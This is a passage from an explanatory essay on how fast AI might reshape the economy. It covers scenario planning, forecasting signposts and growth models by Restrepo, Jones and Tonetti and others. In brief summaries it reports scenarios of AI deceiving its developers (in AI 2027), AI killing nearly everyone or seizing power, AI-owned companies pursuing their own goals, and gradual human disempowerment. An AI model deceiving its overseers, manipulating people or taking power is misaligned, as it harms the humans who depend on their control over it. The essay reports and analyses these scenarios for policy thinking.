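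AI systems could also trade mainly with one another and run their own mines, power stations and chip factories. Human habits would then limit only the part of the economy that still served humans. This is the modern form of Vinge's answer to Benford. Such an economy would require machines that can do physical work as well as office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. Narayanan's example is a new medical treatment, whose trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. A superintelligence might choose better drugs to test and waste fewer trials, but it could not find out in a week whether a drug is safe to take for five years. Other obstacles are legal, because governments forbid some uses of AI, often for good reasons, and would have to change the rules before those uses could begin.

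This answer works well for medicine and less well for insurance claims. It also does not rule out an economy in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. Narayanan says such an economy would be disastrous for human dignity and democracy even if the systems had exactly the goals their makers intended, and that people should use policy to prevent it. He and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction". The forecast that change will take decades therefore depends partly on governments and companies following their advice, even when competitors do not.

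### Observations that would decide it

Slow effects in 2026 are compatible with both views. Someone who expects sudden change once AI can run whole companies would also expect national statistics to move little before then. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

A better test would start when AI can do an entire job reliably and for less than a person costs. Suppose that happens for insurance claims in 2028. If most insurers still employed people to handle claims in 2040, though no law required it, Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would have passed a hard test. If nearly all those staff had gone by 2031, the slowest stage would have taken three years. Narayanan and Kapoor want to turn their agent-testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that shows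 when agents cross such thresholds in different fields. They expect those moments to test their claims about outside barriers much more severely.

Vinge named two other signs that a singularity was developing. One is lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between industries. The other is that the most effective research organisations are no longer short of skilled people. The second sign may appear first at AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervise the work.

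Independent trials have been less impressive. Narayanan's group and others gave agents research problems that human teams had already solved but not yet published, so that the teams could judge the results and the agents could not look up the answers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering in two such cases, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but a series of accepted results would count against the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

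They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, so the result does not refute the prediction, but it weakens the broader claim that machines can far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks, such as chess.

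Anyone who watches for such signs also has to decide whose progress to measure. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Anders Sandberg warned that differences between groups will grow if technology advances faster than knowledge of it spreads. Twenty companies could reorganise completely around AI while the national average hardly moved. A government that followed only the average might not notice the change until those companies had become too powerful to regulate.

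### Order and pace without a destination

Narayanan and Kapoor claim to foresee the order of the stages and roughly how long the last one will take, but not what AI will do to society, even within three to five years and even if the models stop improving. Many people expected AI to disrupt elections, which it mostly did not do, but few expected that so many users would form attachments to chatbots or that some would develop delusions while talking to them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted.

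*AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, does not predict what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, despite pressure to do so. It says "We do not know" about what follows the period it describes. It argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial society, but futile to try to predict computers.

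In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that during that period AI will do every task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, such as deciding what to do in a new situation, because they will not trust machines to cope with "unknown unknowns". His slides compare this with the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

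But a slow transition can end where Hanson's fast one does. If machines also learn to do the unspecified work, and owners can copy them cheaply, competition could push human wages below the cost of living in 2080 just as it could in 2040. The extra forty years would give people time to notice falling wages, buy shares or change the tax system. The extra time would help much less with a change that is hard to reverse, such as letting AI systems own companies, if people recognised the mistake only after those companies controlled most of the economy.

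## The view that one should prepare for many futures instead of forecasting one

Nobody can be sure that change will be slow enough for people to adapt as it happens. A government that had planned for forty years of office reorganisation would be unprepared if cheap uploads arrived and wages collapsed within two years. Some writers therefore advise against relying on any single forecast. They work out several *scenarios*, consistent stories of possible futures, without claiming that any of them is the most likely. Then they look for actions that would help in most of them, and for *signposts*, events that would show which scenario is happening.

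### Choosing without reliable probabilities

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research institute RAND, recommends a method called *robust decision making* for long-range policy. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in a very large number of possible futures, find the futures in which it does badly, and revise it. They judge a policy by its *regret*, the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. A robust policy has fairly low regret in almost every future, even if it is not the best choice in any of them. The book argues that a common method, giving each future a probability and taking the action with the best average outcome, breaks down for long-range policy because experts disagree about the probabilities and often about how the system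 works.

Suppose a country pays its pensions out of a tax on wages. It could keep the tax, or replace it at once with a large public fund that owns shares. It could also start a small fund and pass a law that enlarges it whenever wages fall below an agreed percentage of national income. The scores below are invented, and 100 is the best possible result.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Wages fall over forty years | Wages collapse within five years | Largest regret |
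|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wage tax | 90 | 50 | 10 | 75 |
| Large fund at once | 50 | 80 | 85 | 40 |
| Small fund that grows automatically | 80 | 75 | 65 | 20 |

The small fund is not the best choice in any single future, but it is always close to the best. If the two futures with falling wages are equally likely, it also has the best average result whenever the chance of a stall is between about 30% and 80%. Officials therefore still need rough probabilities, but they don't have to agree on them. One who puts the chance of a stall at 40% and one who puts it at 70% can vote for the same law.

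The scores are also guesses, and better computers do not change that. Vinge (2007) said in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that broad experience would be a better guide than scenarios. People know which habits damage the heart because researchers followed thousands of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, for decades. Researchers cannot follow thousands of civilisations in the same way, and no country has yet run a pension fund through a collapse in wages.

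### Vinge's scenarios and signposts

Vinge thought life after superhuman minds was unknowable, but he gave practical advice about the years before them. In 2005 he told an audience of programmers not to "buy a single grand projection" but to work out a variety of credible scenarios. His model was the scenario planning that oil companies had used to think about future prices.

He based three of his four scenarios on what can happen to exponential growth in computing power. The growth can collapse, for example if nearly every machine depends on the same kinds of chip and an electromagnetic pulse destroys them all. It can level off, perhaps because programmers cannot manage software above a certain complexity, and later generations then spend their careers patching old programs. Or it can continue long enough to produce superhuman minds. In the fourth scenario, governments use cheap computing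 to enforce the law everywhere.

In 1998 Vinge had already suggested how people might tell whether progress was levelling off or a singularity was coming. He imagined a law, which he did not claim was true, under which each tenfold increase in hardware power adds only the same fixed amount to the effectiveness of software. Under this law, ambitious software projects would keep failing, and programmers would go on specifying what their systems do. If a singularity were coming, engineers would start to get results from very large systems by methods closer to biology, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in terms of animals. Today's language models, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, fit this second description better.

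Vinge saw that failed projects are a poor signpost, because some would happen on the way to a singularity as well. Suppose levelling off and a singularity look equally likely at first, and large failures have a 90% chance of occurring if progress levels off and a 70% chance if a singularity is coming. Large failures would then raise the probability of levelling off only from 50% to 56%. An event with an 80% chance if progress levels off and a 10% chance if a singularity is coming would raise it to 89%. An event, however dramatic, is therefore a useful signpost only if it is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others.

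In the 2007 talk, Vinge looked for actions that would help if no singularity came. He called the early years of that future the "Age of Failed Dreams" and described three ways events might then unfold: a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a long golden age, or a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which could survive a disaster here in all three cases, and thought they would probably matter after a singularity too. But he admitted that cheap access to space comes close to giving its owners a weapon of mass destruction. Even this robust action could therefore do great harm in a world already near war.

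### Porter's scenario matrix

A planner who invents scenarios one at a time may just write down the futures that already interest her. Mitchell Porter, who also commented on Vinge in 1998, proposed a more systematic method. The planner collects all the known scenarios, including those without a singularity, and finds the assumptions on which they differ. She turns each assumption into a question and gives each question its own axis in a table. Each cell is one possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a scenario that nobody has yet developed.

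The table below has eight cells, one for each combination of answers to three questions with two possible answers each. Change is fast if machines take over most work within about five years, and slow if this takes several decades. One power dominates if a single company, government or AI system can stop rivals from arising. Such a power is called a singleton.

| Which comes first | Speed | Power | What happens |
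|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Fast | Many | As Hanson predicts, investors copy the best workers until wages barely cover hardware. Other humans live on property or charity. |
| Uploads | Fast | One | A government copies a few hundred loyal experts into an army and a civil service before its rivals have any uploads. |
| Uploads | Slow | Many | Hardware stays expensive, so uploads enter one profession at a time, and courts in different countries disagree about their rights. |
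| Uploads | Slow | One | A world authority licenses every copy and keeps upload wages high by issuing few licences. |
| AI | Fast | Many | Rival firms hand whole departments to AI systems, because a firm that waits goes bankrupt. |
| AI | Fast | One | One system, or the people who control it, decides what everyone else receives. |
| AI | Slow | Many | As Narayanan and Kapoor expect, firms reorganise over decades and governments adapt their laws along the way. |
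| AI | Slow | One | One company gradually acquires so many chips and data centres that governments cannot function without it. |

The matrix draws attention to futures that a single forecast gives little attention. Hanson treats strict population control as an exception that would make his prediction about wages wrong, but one scenario in the matrix centres on it.

Some effects appear in all eight cells. Electricity and computing hardware matter more because the new minds need both. Computer security also matters more, since a thief who copies a file may have stolen a skilled worker or kidnapped a person. Somebody has to decide whether a mind that can be copied may own property. People who live by selling ordinary skills lose bargaining power to people who own machines, although a dominant power could offset this by limiting copies or paying everyone an income. These effects recur partly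 because every cell assumes cheap, copyable minds, and they need not appear in the Age of Failed Dreams.

Other effects reverse from one future to another. Competition pushes upload wages down to the cost of hardware, while a single authority could hold them far above it. Retraining a forty-year-old clerk makes sense if her new job will last twenty years. But *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes a fast scenario in which governments launch retraining schemes and then realise that machines may take over many of the new jobs within a year. A law that treats every machine mind as a person would protect uploads, but it might also give property and power to AI systems that feel nothing.

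The effect of releasing powerful AI models for anyone to run depends on who holds power. A release may mainly help criminals and terrorists if many groups are already competing, but it may be the best way to stop a single company that is about to dominate. Choosing a policy on open models therefore requires judging the balance of power, whereas spending on computer security is useful in either case.

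The matrix soon becomes unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells and twenty give over a million. In his reply to Porter, Vinge said that planners often gain from concentrating on three or four scenarios and a few wild cards, but he found the "spreadsheet" attractive for a subject like the singularity. He added that a novelist could find stories in almost every cell.

### One long story or several short ones

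*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells one story in detail, at times month by month, instead of laying out a matrix. Scott Alexander, who had found the level of detail in Hanson's book odd, was one of its writers. The writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, and they used role-playing exercises to explore how governments and companies might react. In the story, an invented company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its staff find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and a small group of people ends up in control of superintelligence.

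Writing a scenario as a continuous story requires details that can be left out of a table. The cell "AI, fast, one power" omits who finds out about the new system, how long the next data centre takes to build and why rival governments fail to intervene. In working these out, a writer may discover that the cell makes no sense. But the writer explores only one answer to most of these questions, and readers can't tell how much would change with another.

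*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, each with two endings. In the mildest scenario, AI progress stalls for lack of good data and most people end up with cheap, useful tools. In the most extreme ending, AI systems with conflicting goals agree to build a common successor, which leaves humans a few comfortable reserves. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or several lead.

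The Centre for Future Generations used a version of Porter's matrix. It says its team began with 25 factors and kept nine that could be treated as yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI makes AI research at least three times faster. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-writer of *AI 2027*, published a story in 2021 that gave the team early ideas about which factors to track. A single story can therefore supply questions for a matrix even if its predictions turn out wrong.

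The value of preparing for many futures depends largely on which ones planners leave out. The team excluded futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. A government that used only these scenarios would tend to overrate the case for restricting open models. The team also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China before AI greatly speeds up its own development. Yet governments have raced to build weapons that they only expected to work. The United States began its atomic bomb programme partly because it feared a German bomb, though Germany never built one.

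The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that British officials first created in 2023. To make the original set, officials combined two extreme answers to each of five questions, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The new set leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against it. It gives no probabilities.

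The officials rewrote their descriptions of the future after only three years because AI and world politics had changed so much. But when they reviewed their five original questions about the future, they kept them nearly unchanged, apart from making the effect on jobs a sixth question.

### Preparation that cannot wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists decisions that people may face, but doesn't describe complete futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to pack a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that once the research effort of AI systems matches that of humans, it could grow at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by about 4%. At that rate, the combined effort would be about 13 times as large after one year. Progress would be slower wherever experiments are slow or expensive.

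Human decisions would not speed up to match the pace of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Their list of "grand challenges" includes AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to seize power, new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

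Some preparation may have to happen before superintelligence arrives, though one could object that the only task that matters now is making it do what its makers intend. If that fails, no other preparation will help, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection for some problems. For example, there is little point in people searching for drugs that an AI system will soon find much faster. But a politician might use a less advanced system to take over a country, and then control the superintelligence that was supposed to restore democracy. Some chances to influence lasting rules also pass early. Countries are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, and such rules can last for decades, as the last major treaty on outer space has for nearly sixty years. New institutions take years to negotiate, however good the advice.

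Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of controlling all the resources that superintelligence brings. Both may prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble on the whole, because the first half is worth far more to them than the second. A country that has won, or knows it will win, has no reason to share, so a reliable forecast would do harm by preventing the agreement. Even without such a forecast, each side would need a way to make the other keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard.

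This argument conflicts with Vinge's view that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. If he is right, people should plan mainly for futures without a singularity, because their plans can make a difference only in those futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early decisions about power and law could shape what follows for a very long time. Their view assumes that some human arrangements will survive the arrival of superintelligent minds, though it doesn't require knowing what those minds will think of.

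Several of their proposals, such as training officials to use AI advice and building AI tools that check arguments, would help with many challenges at once. A much less robust proposal is to speed up progress in AI algorithms now, which they suggest could start the explosion earlier and spread it over a longer period, making the fastest phase easier to manage. This might help if an explosion is coming anyway, but it would bring the danger closer if the explosion would otherwise stall or if researchers need the extra years to learn how to control AI.

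### Persuasive details and missing futures

Any scenario, including Hanson's, becomes less probable with each added detail, but it may also become easier to believe. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though relations could also break off without an invasion. Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake, because each step in its scenario makes the next seem natural.

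Supporters of scenarios reply that even an improbable one can be useful. A hospital that rehearses for an earthquake may find that its generators don't start, and repairing them will also help in a flood. This is a good defence of using scenarios as rehearsals, but it doesn't justify a student giving up medicine because one scenario has machines replacing doctors by 2029.

Even a larger set of scenarios can leave out the future that happens. Vinge told his audience to "confess" that scenarios do not cover every surprise. Gizmodo's summary of an essay he wrote in 2008 lists five routes to superhuman intelligence, including better human brains and a worldwide network of people and computers. Uploading is not on the list, and the matrix above omits four of the five routes. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that most of the technologies that matter might be ones nobody has imagined.

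Planners can respond by building up resources that are useful in many futures, such as secure computers, public savings and officials who can act quickly. But a plan that helps slightly in every future may be too weak in the ones where it matters most. For example, good AI advice for ministers achieves little if one company already controls the army. Robust decision making tries to avoid this problem by starting with modest measures and expanding them when a signpost appears, as with the small pension fund.

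That works only if the signpost appears early enough. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge distinguished a soft take-off, which takes years, from a hard take-off, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Wage statistics come out monthly or quarterly, so a law that depended on them would respond long after a hard take-off was over. Secrecy could hide other signposts. In 1998 Vinge imagined two states racing to build military superintelligence, each spying on the other and taking greater risks as the race neared its end. The public might see no sign of the race until one state had won.

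MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to agree beforehand on an earlier signpost that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the moment when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. This is hard to measure. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research does not show how near that moment is, because an AI system can do much of the labour on a project that a person leads. Unless companies and governments settle on one measure in advance, the time to act could pass while they argue about whether the moment has come.

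## Whether economic theory still holds when machines do all the work

A pension fund that grows when wages fall is useful only if economists are right about who earns what once machines can do every job. They developed their theories in a world where people do most of the work, own nearly everything and do all the consuming. Several economists have worked out what happens to wages and growth if machines take over the work but ownership and consumption stay the same. Critics reply that strong AI could change those as well.

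### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), assumes that computers can do any useful work if they have enough computing power, and that the world's computing power keeps growing until it is very large. Useful work here includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and even therapy. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of artificial experts who knew them perfectly.

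He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is work the economy must do more of to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, moving goods and keeping order. *Supplementary* work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. An economy a thousand times larger would need far more electricity, but it would not need more string quartets. Restrepo's own examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

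Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. Suppose computers ran the factories but only people could run the power stations. As computing power grew, there would be more factories but no more electricity. Electricity would become so valuable that someone would automate the power stations, even if that took an enormous amount of computing. People may keep some supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, because computing power earns more elsewhere.

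After that, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker and no supplementary work, the model comes down to three formulas:

- output = A × (Q + C × H)
- wage = A × C
- labour share = C × H / (Q + C × H)

If one worker's job takes C units of computing power and each unit produces A units of output, no firm will pay a worker more than A × C, because it could rent the computing power instead. Competition also stops firms from paying much less, because hiring a worker frees C units of computing power, which can produce A × C elsewhere.

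Suppose there are 100 workers, each job takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit produces $5,000 a year.

| Computing power | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 units | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

If these workers earned $40,000 before strong AI, each now earns a quarter more, although the labour share has fallen to 1%. The share tends to zero because computing power grows while the number of workers does not. Workers who still hold supplementary jobs earn less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

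Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. That is millions of times more than ordinary computers could perform with all the Sun's power, but the result doesn't depend on this estimate. If a brain performs 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range he gives, all the human brains now alive perform about 10^28. Computers would need only a hundred times that to reduce the labour share to about 1%.

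### Whether wages would fall

Hanson's copied lawyer earns less whenever hardware becomes cheaper, while Restrepo's workers keep the same wage however many computers there are. The results differ because copies of the lawyer compete for a limited amount of legal work, so each extra copy lowers the rent that hardware can earn. In Restrepo's model, computers do all the bottleneck work, and each new one can do whatever work is most needed. The millionth computer therefore adds as much output as the first, and cheaper hardware raises its owners' profits without lowering wages.

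Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before strong AI. A small group of workers could always leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy they must already earn at least that much, because otherwise leaving would raise total output.

The proof fails if the economy also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, as Restrepo points out. Suppose a village leaves the wider economy to grow its own food on fields it rents for $1,000 each. If the owner of a data centre offers $50,000 a field, the villagers cannot afford to farm. Restrepo answers that people also own land, and that their combined income from land and labour would still rise. This is true of the total, but it doesn't help a villager who owns no land.

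*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and lower the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Korinek has argued elsewhere that workers should compare their wages with the prices of what they buy. Food takes a lot of energy to produce, and he expects wages to fall faster than energy prices.

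Wages may also rise for a long time before they fall. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, and then collapse. People who can do the last unautomated tasks are scarce, so they earn a premium until machines learn those tasks too. Restrepo finds a similar drop when computing power is plentiful and software limits automation. When computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. A decade of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

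### Extrapolating from past growth

Hanson forecasts that an upload economy would double about every month, based partly on past growth. In round figures, he puts the doubling time of the human economy at 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 67 times faster with industry. Another speedup in that range would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months.

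This assumes that a third jump will happen and will resemble the first two. Two cases are very few to generalise from, and there are no economic records from the Stone Age. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, note that scholars disagree about how reliable the data for early periods are.

Unlike the extrapolation, a model that Hanson published in 2001 includes a mechanism for faster growth. Machines at first do only the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage, and later do most jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, close to the rate at which computers were improving. At 40%, the economy doubles about every two years, roughly 25 times slower than the forecast of doubling every month. Because the model used cautious figures, it doesn't refute that forecast, but the forecast needs support from another source.

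### Why growth might explode

Economists call growth in world output of more than 30% a year *explosive growth*. The main argument for expecting it is that strong AI could restore a feedback loop that drove growth for most of history. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. With strong AI, a society that can turn output into computers can turn it into workers. Tom Davidson set out this case in 2021 and put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

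Whether the loop explodes depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that, in the long run, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling all the machines and artificial workers also doubles output directly, the two effects multiply output by about 2.5. The rate at which output increases is then proportional to output raised to the power 1.32. A power of 1 would give steady percentage growth, but at 1.32 each doubling takes only about 80% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, all later ones would fit into the following forty. Mathematically, output would become infinite after about fifty years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process first.

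In their second argument, growth doesn't depend on new ideas. If artificial workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow explosively just by saving part of its output and using it to make more of these workers. They estimate that an artificial worker as productive as the average American would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, saving a fifth of output is enough. At more than $150,000, growth would stay below 30% even if people saved everything. The hardware for the upload in the earlier estimate costs $500 million, more than 3,000 times that limit. Strong AI could therefore produce this kind of growth long before uploads could.

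Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and that higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, output grows toward infinity within six years.

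AI also does research in Restrepo's model, but growth does not explode. If computing power grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu use, output grows steadily at about 40% a year. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu let people spend extra output on more artificial workers, which produces the explosion. Their assumption seems more realistic at first, since companies that earn more from computers usually buy more of them. Restrepo's would become more realistic if chip factories or power stations could not expand any faster.

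Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it relies on applying growth models to conditions that nobody has observed. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries cooperated for a long time despite each having a strong incentive to stop cooperating.

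### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had shown in an earlier model how growth could stay moderate even if machines did nearly everything. Suppose making a loaf takes milling and baking. A mill that works infinitely fast makes flour almost free, but the number of loaves still depends on the bakers. As milling gets cheaper, baking makes up most of the price of bread, so further improvements to the mill hardly matter. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The three also found that explosive growth remained possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

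Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. They call the slowest tasks *weak links*. If machines do some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of national output that now goes to those tasks and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so perfect automation of it would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. All the work that people could do at a computer accounts for perhaps a third. Perfect automation of this would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

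They also simulated what happens as automation spreads. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The slower forecast depends on an uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in past decades, a step they call heroic. From the answers, they calculate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same task. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

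Their model can also reverse Restrepo's result about the labour share. Suppose people must always do 5% of essential tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night. Perfect automation of the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. The automated tasks would cost almost nothing, so nearly all income would go to labour. Restrepo's labour share falls to zero because he assumes that machines can do every essential task. In the slower simulation, the economy grows at almost the same rate for 75 years whether or not machines ever do the last few tasks, so no one could tell in advance from growth figures which result was coming.

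Cunningham argues in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished essay from 2026, that these bottlenecks are no objection, because an economy that still needs people for some task does not yet have strong AI. He imagines 100 million artificial workers whose number doubles every year. In a standard model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling all labour raises output by almost 60% (his draft says by a third). Output would soon nearly double each year as factories and machines caught up. Slow adoption would not prevent this for long. If actual output closed only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, it would still more than double within five years, because potential output would by then be 32 times its starting level.

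Much of the dispute about growth is therefore about when machines will be able to do the last essential tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects little acceleration until they can do the vast majority of these tasks, which he calls weak links. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers forward, since an AI that is superhuman only at programming could help a criminal hack a bank or a virology laboratory. The blog Conversable Economist gives its reading of the essay in the title of a 2026 post, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*. Korinek and Jones, who stress different sides of the question, have since worked on a common model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, uses it to describe modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest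 case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

### Property, preferences and consumers

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, argued that most economic models of a world with strong AI are irrelevant or misleading. He accepts that the mathematics is usually right. But an economist must reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Economists know from experience which factors they can leave out when modeling a human economy, but Kulveit thinks strong AI could make some of those factors decisive.

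Most models assume that property is secure. People's savings are mostly entries in a database, and they can spend them because a state is able and willing to enforce their claims. Totalitarian and colonial governments have often refused to enforce such claims. A model in which people live on income from computers they own therefore assumes that some state will go on protecting human owners, even if they have lost most of their power.

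Economists also usually treat what people want as given. Kulveit compares humans dealing with much more capable minds to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by persuading her, showing her new things or controlling what she hears, and she will probably adopt their religion. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because they are easy to exploit. If adults became equally easy to influence, their purchases would no longer be a reliable guide to what was good for them. Kulveit thinks adults might then need similar protection, and economists could no longer assume that free adults know their own interests.

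In standard theory, profits matter because they eventually reach human owners, who spend them. If AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending is consumption too. If a company that owns itself spent a billion dollars calculating digits of pi, national accounts could record it in much the same way as the same amount spent on hospitals, although no person would be better off.

Other basic categories may fail. Economists can separate labour from capital because a farmer learns new tasks and a tractor does not. AI systems may not fit this division, since they learn as workers do but companies can own and manufacture them. Models of competition also assume that economists can count the competitors, which is difficult if minds copy themselves and merge, as Vinge expected.

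Kulveit applies this to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour away from surgery. If she could start another copy of herself to do the typing, she would only have to pay to run the copy. The principle would still hold, but the secretary's wage might be thousands of times lower than today's minimum wage. At that wage, the trouble of dealing with a slow human could be enough to stop anyone from hiring him.

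As with the details of Hanson's scenario, the chance that every assumption is right shrinks quickly as assumptions are added. Kulveit puts it at 0.6% for ten assumptions that each have a 60% chance of being right. But a forecast can still be right when one of its assumptions is wrong, and a prediction that the labour share will fall could be right even if several are wrong. The same arithmetic counts against Kulveit's own warnings, which also depend on a chain of claims.

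### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) had already described one way property and politics could change. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Voting and consumer choice help, but governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has often had to grant political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

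Strong AI could remove each of these reasons. If machines produce most of the income, the state relies on taxes on AI profits. If machines do the policing, the government no longer has to worry about police disobeying. If machines write and interpret the law, citizens may need AI help to understand it. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares such a government to today's *rentier states*, which rely on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

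Restrepo's formulas show how fast workers could lose this kind of power. If half the workers in the example above go on strike when there are 1,000 units of computing power, output falls by 25%, and the government has to negotiate. With 99,000 units, output falls by 0.5%.

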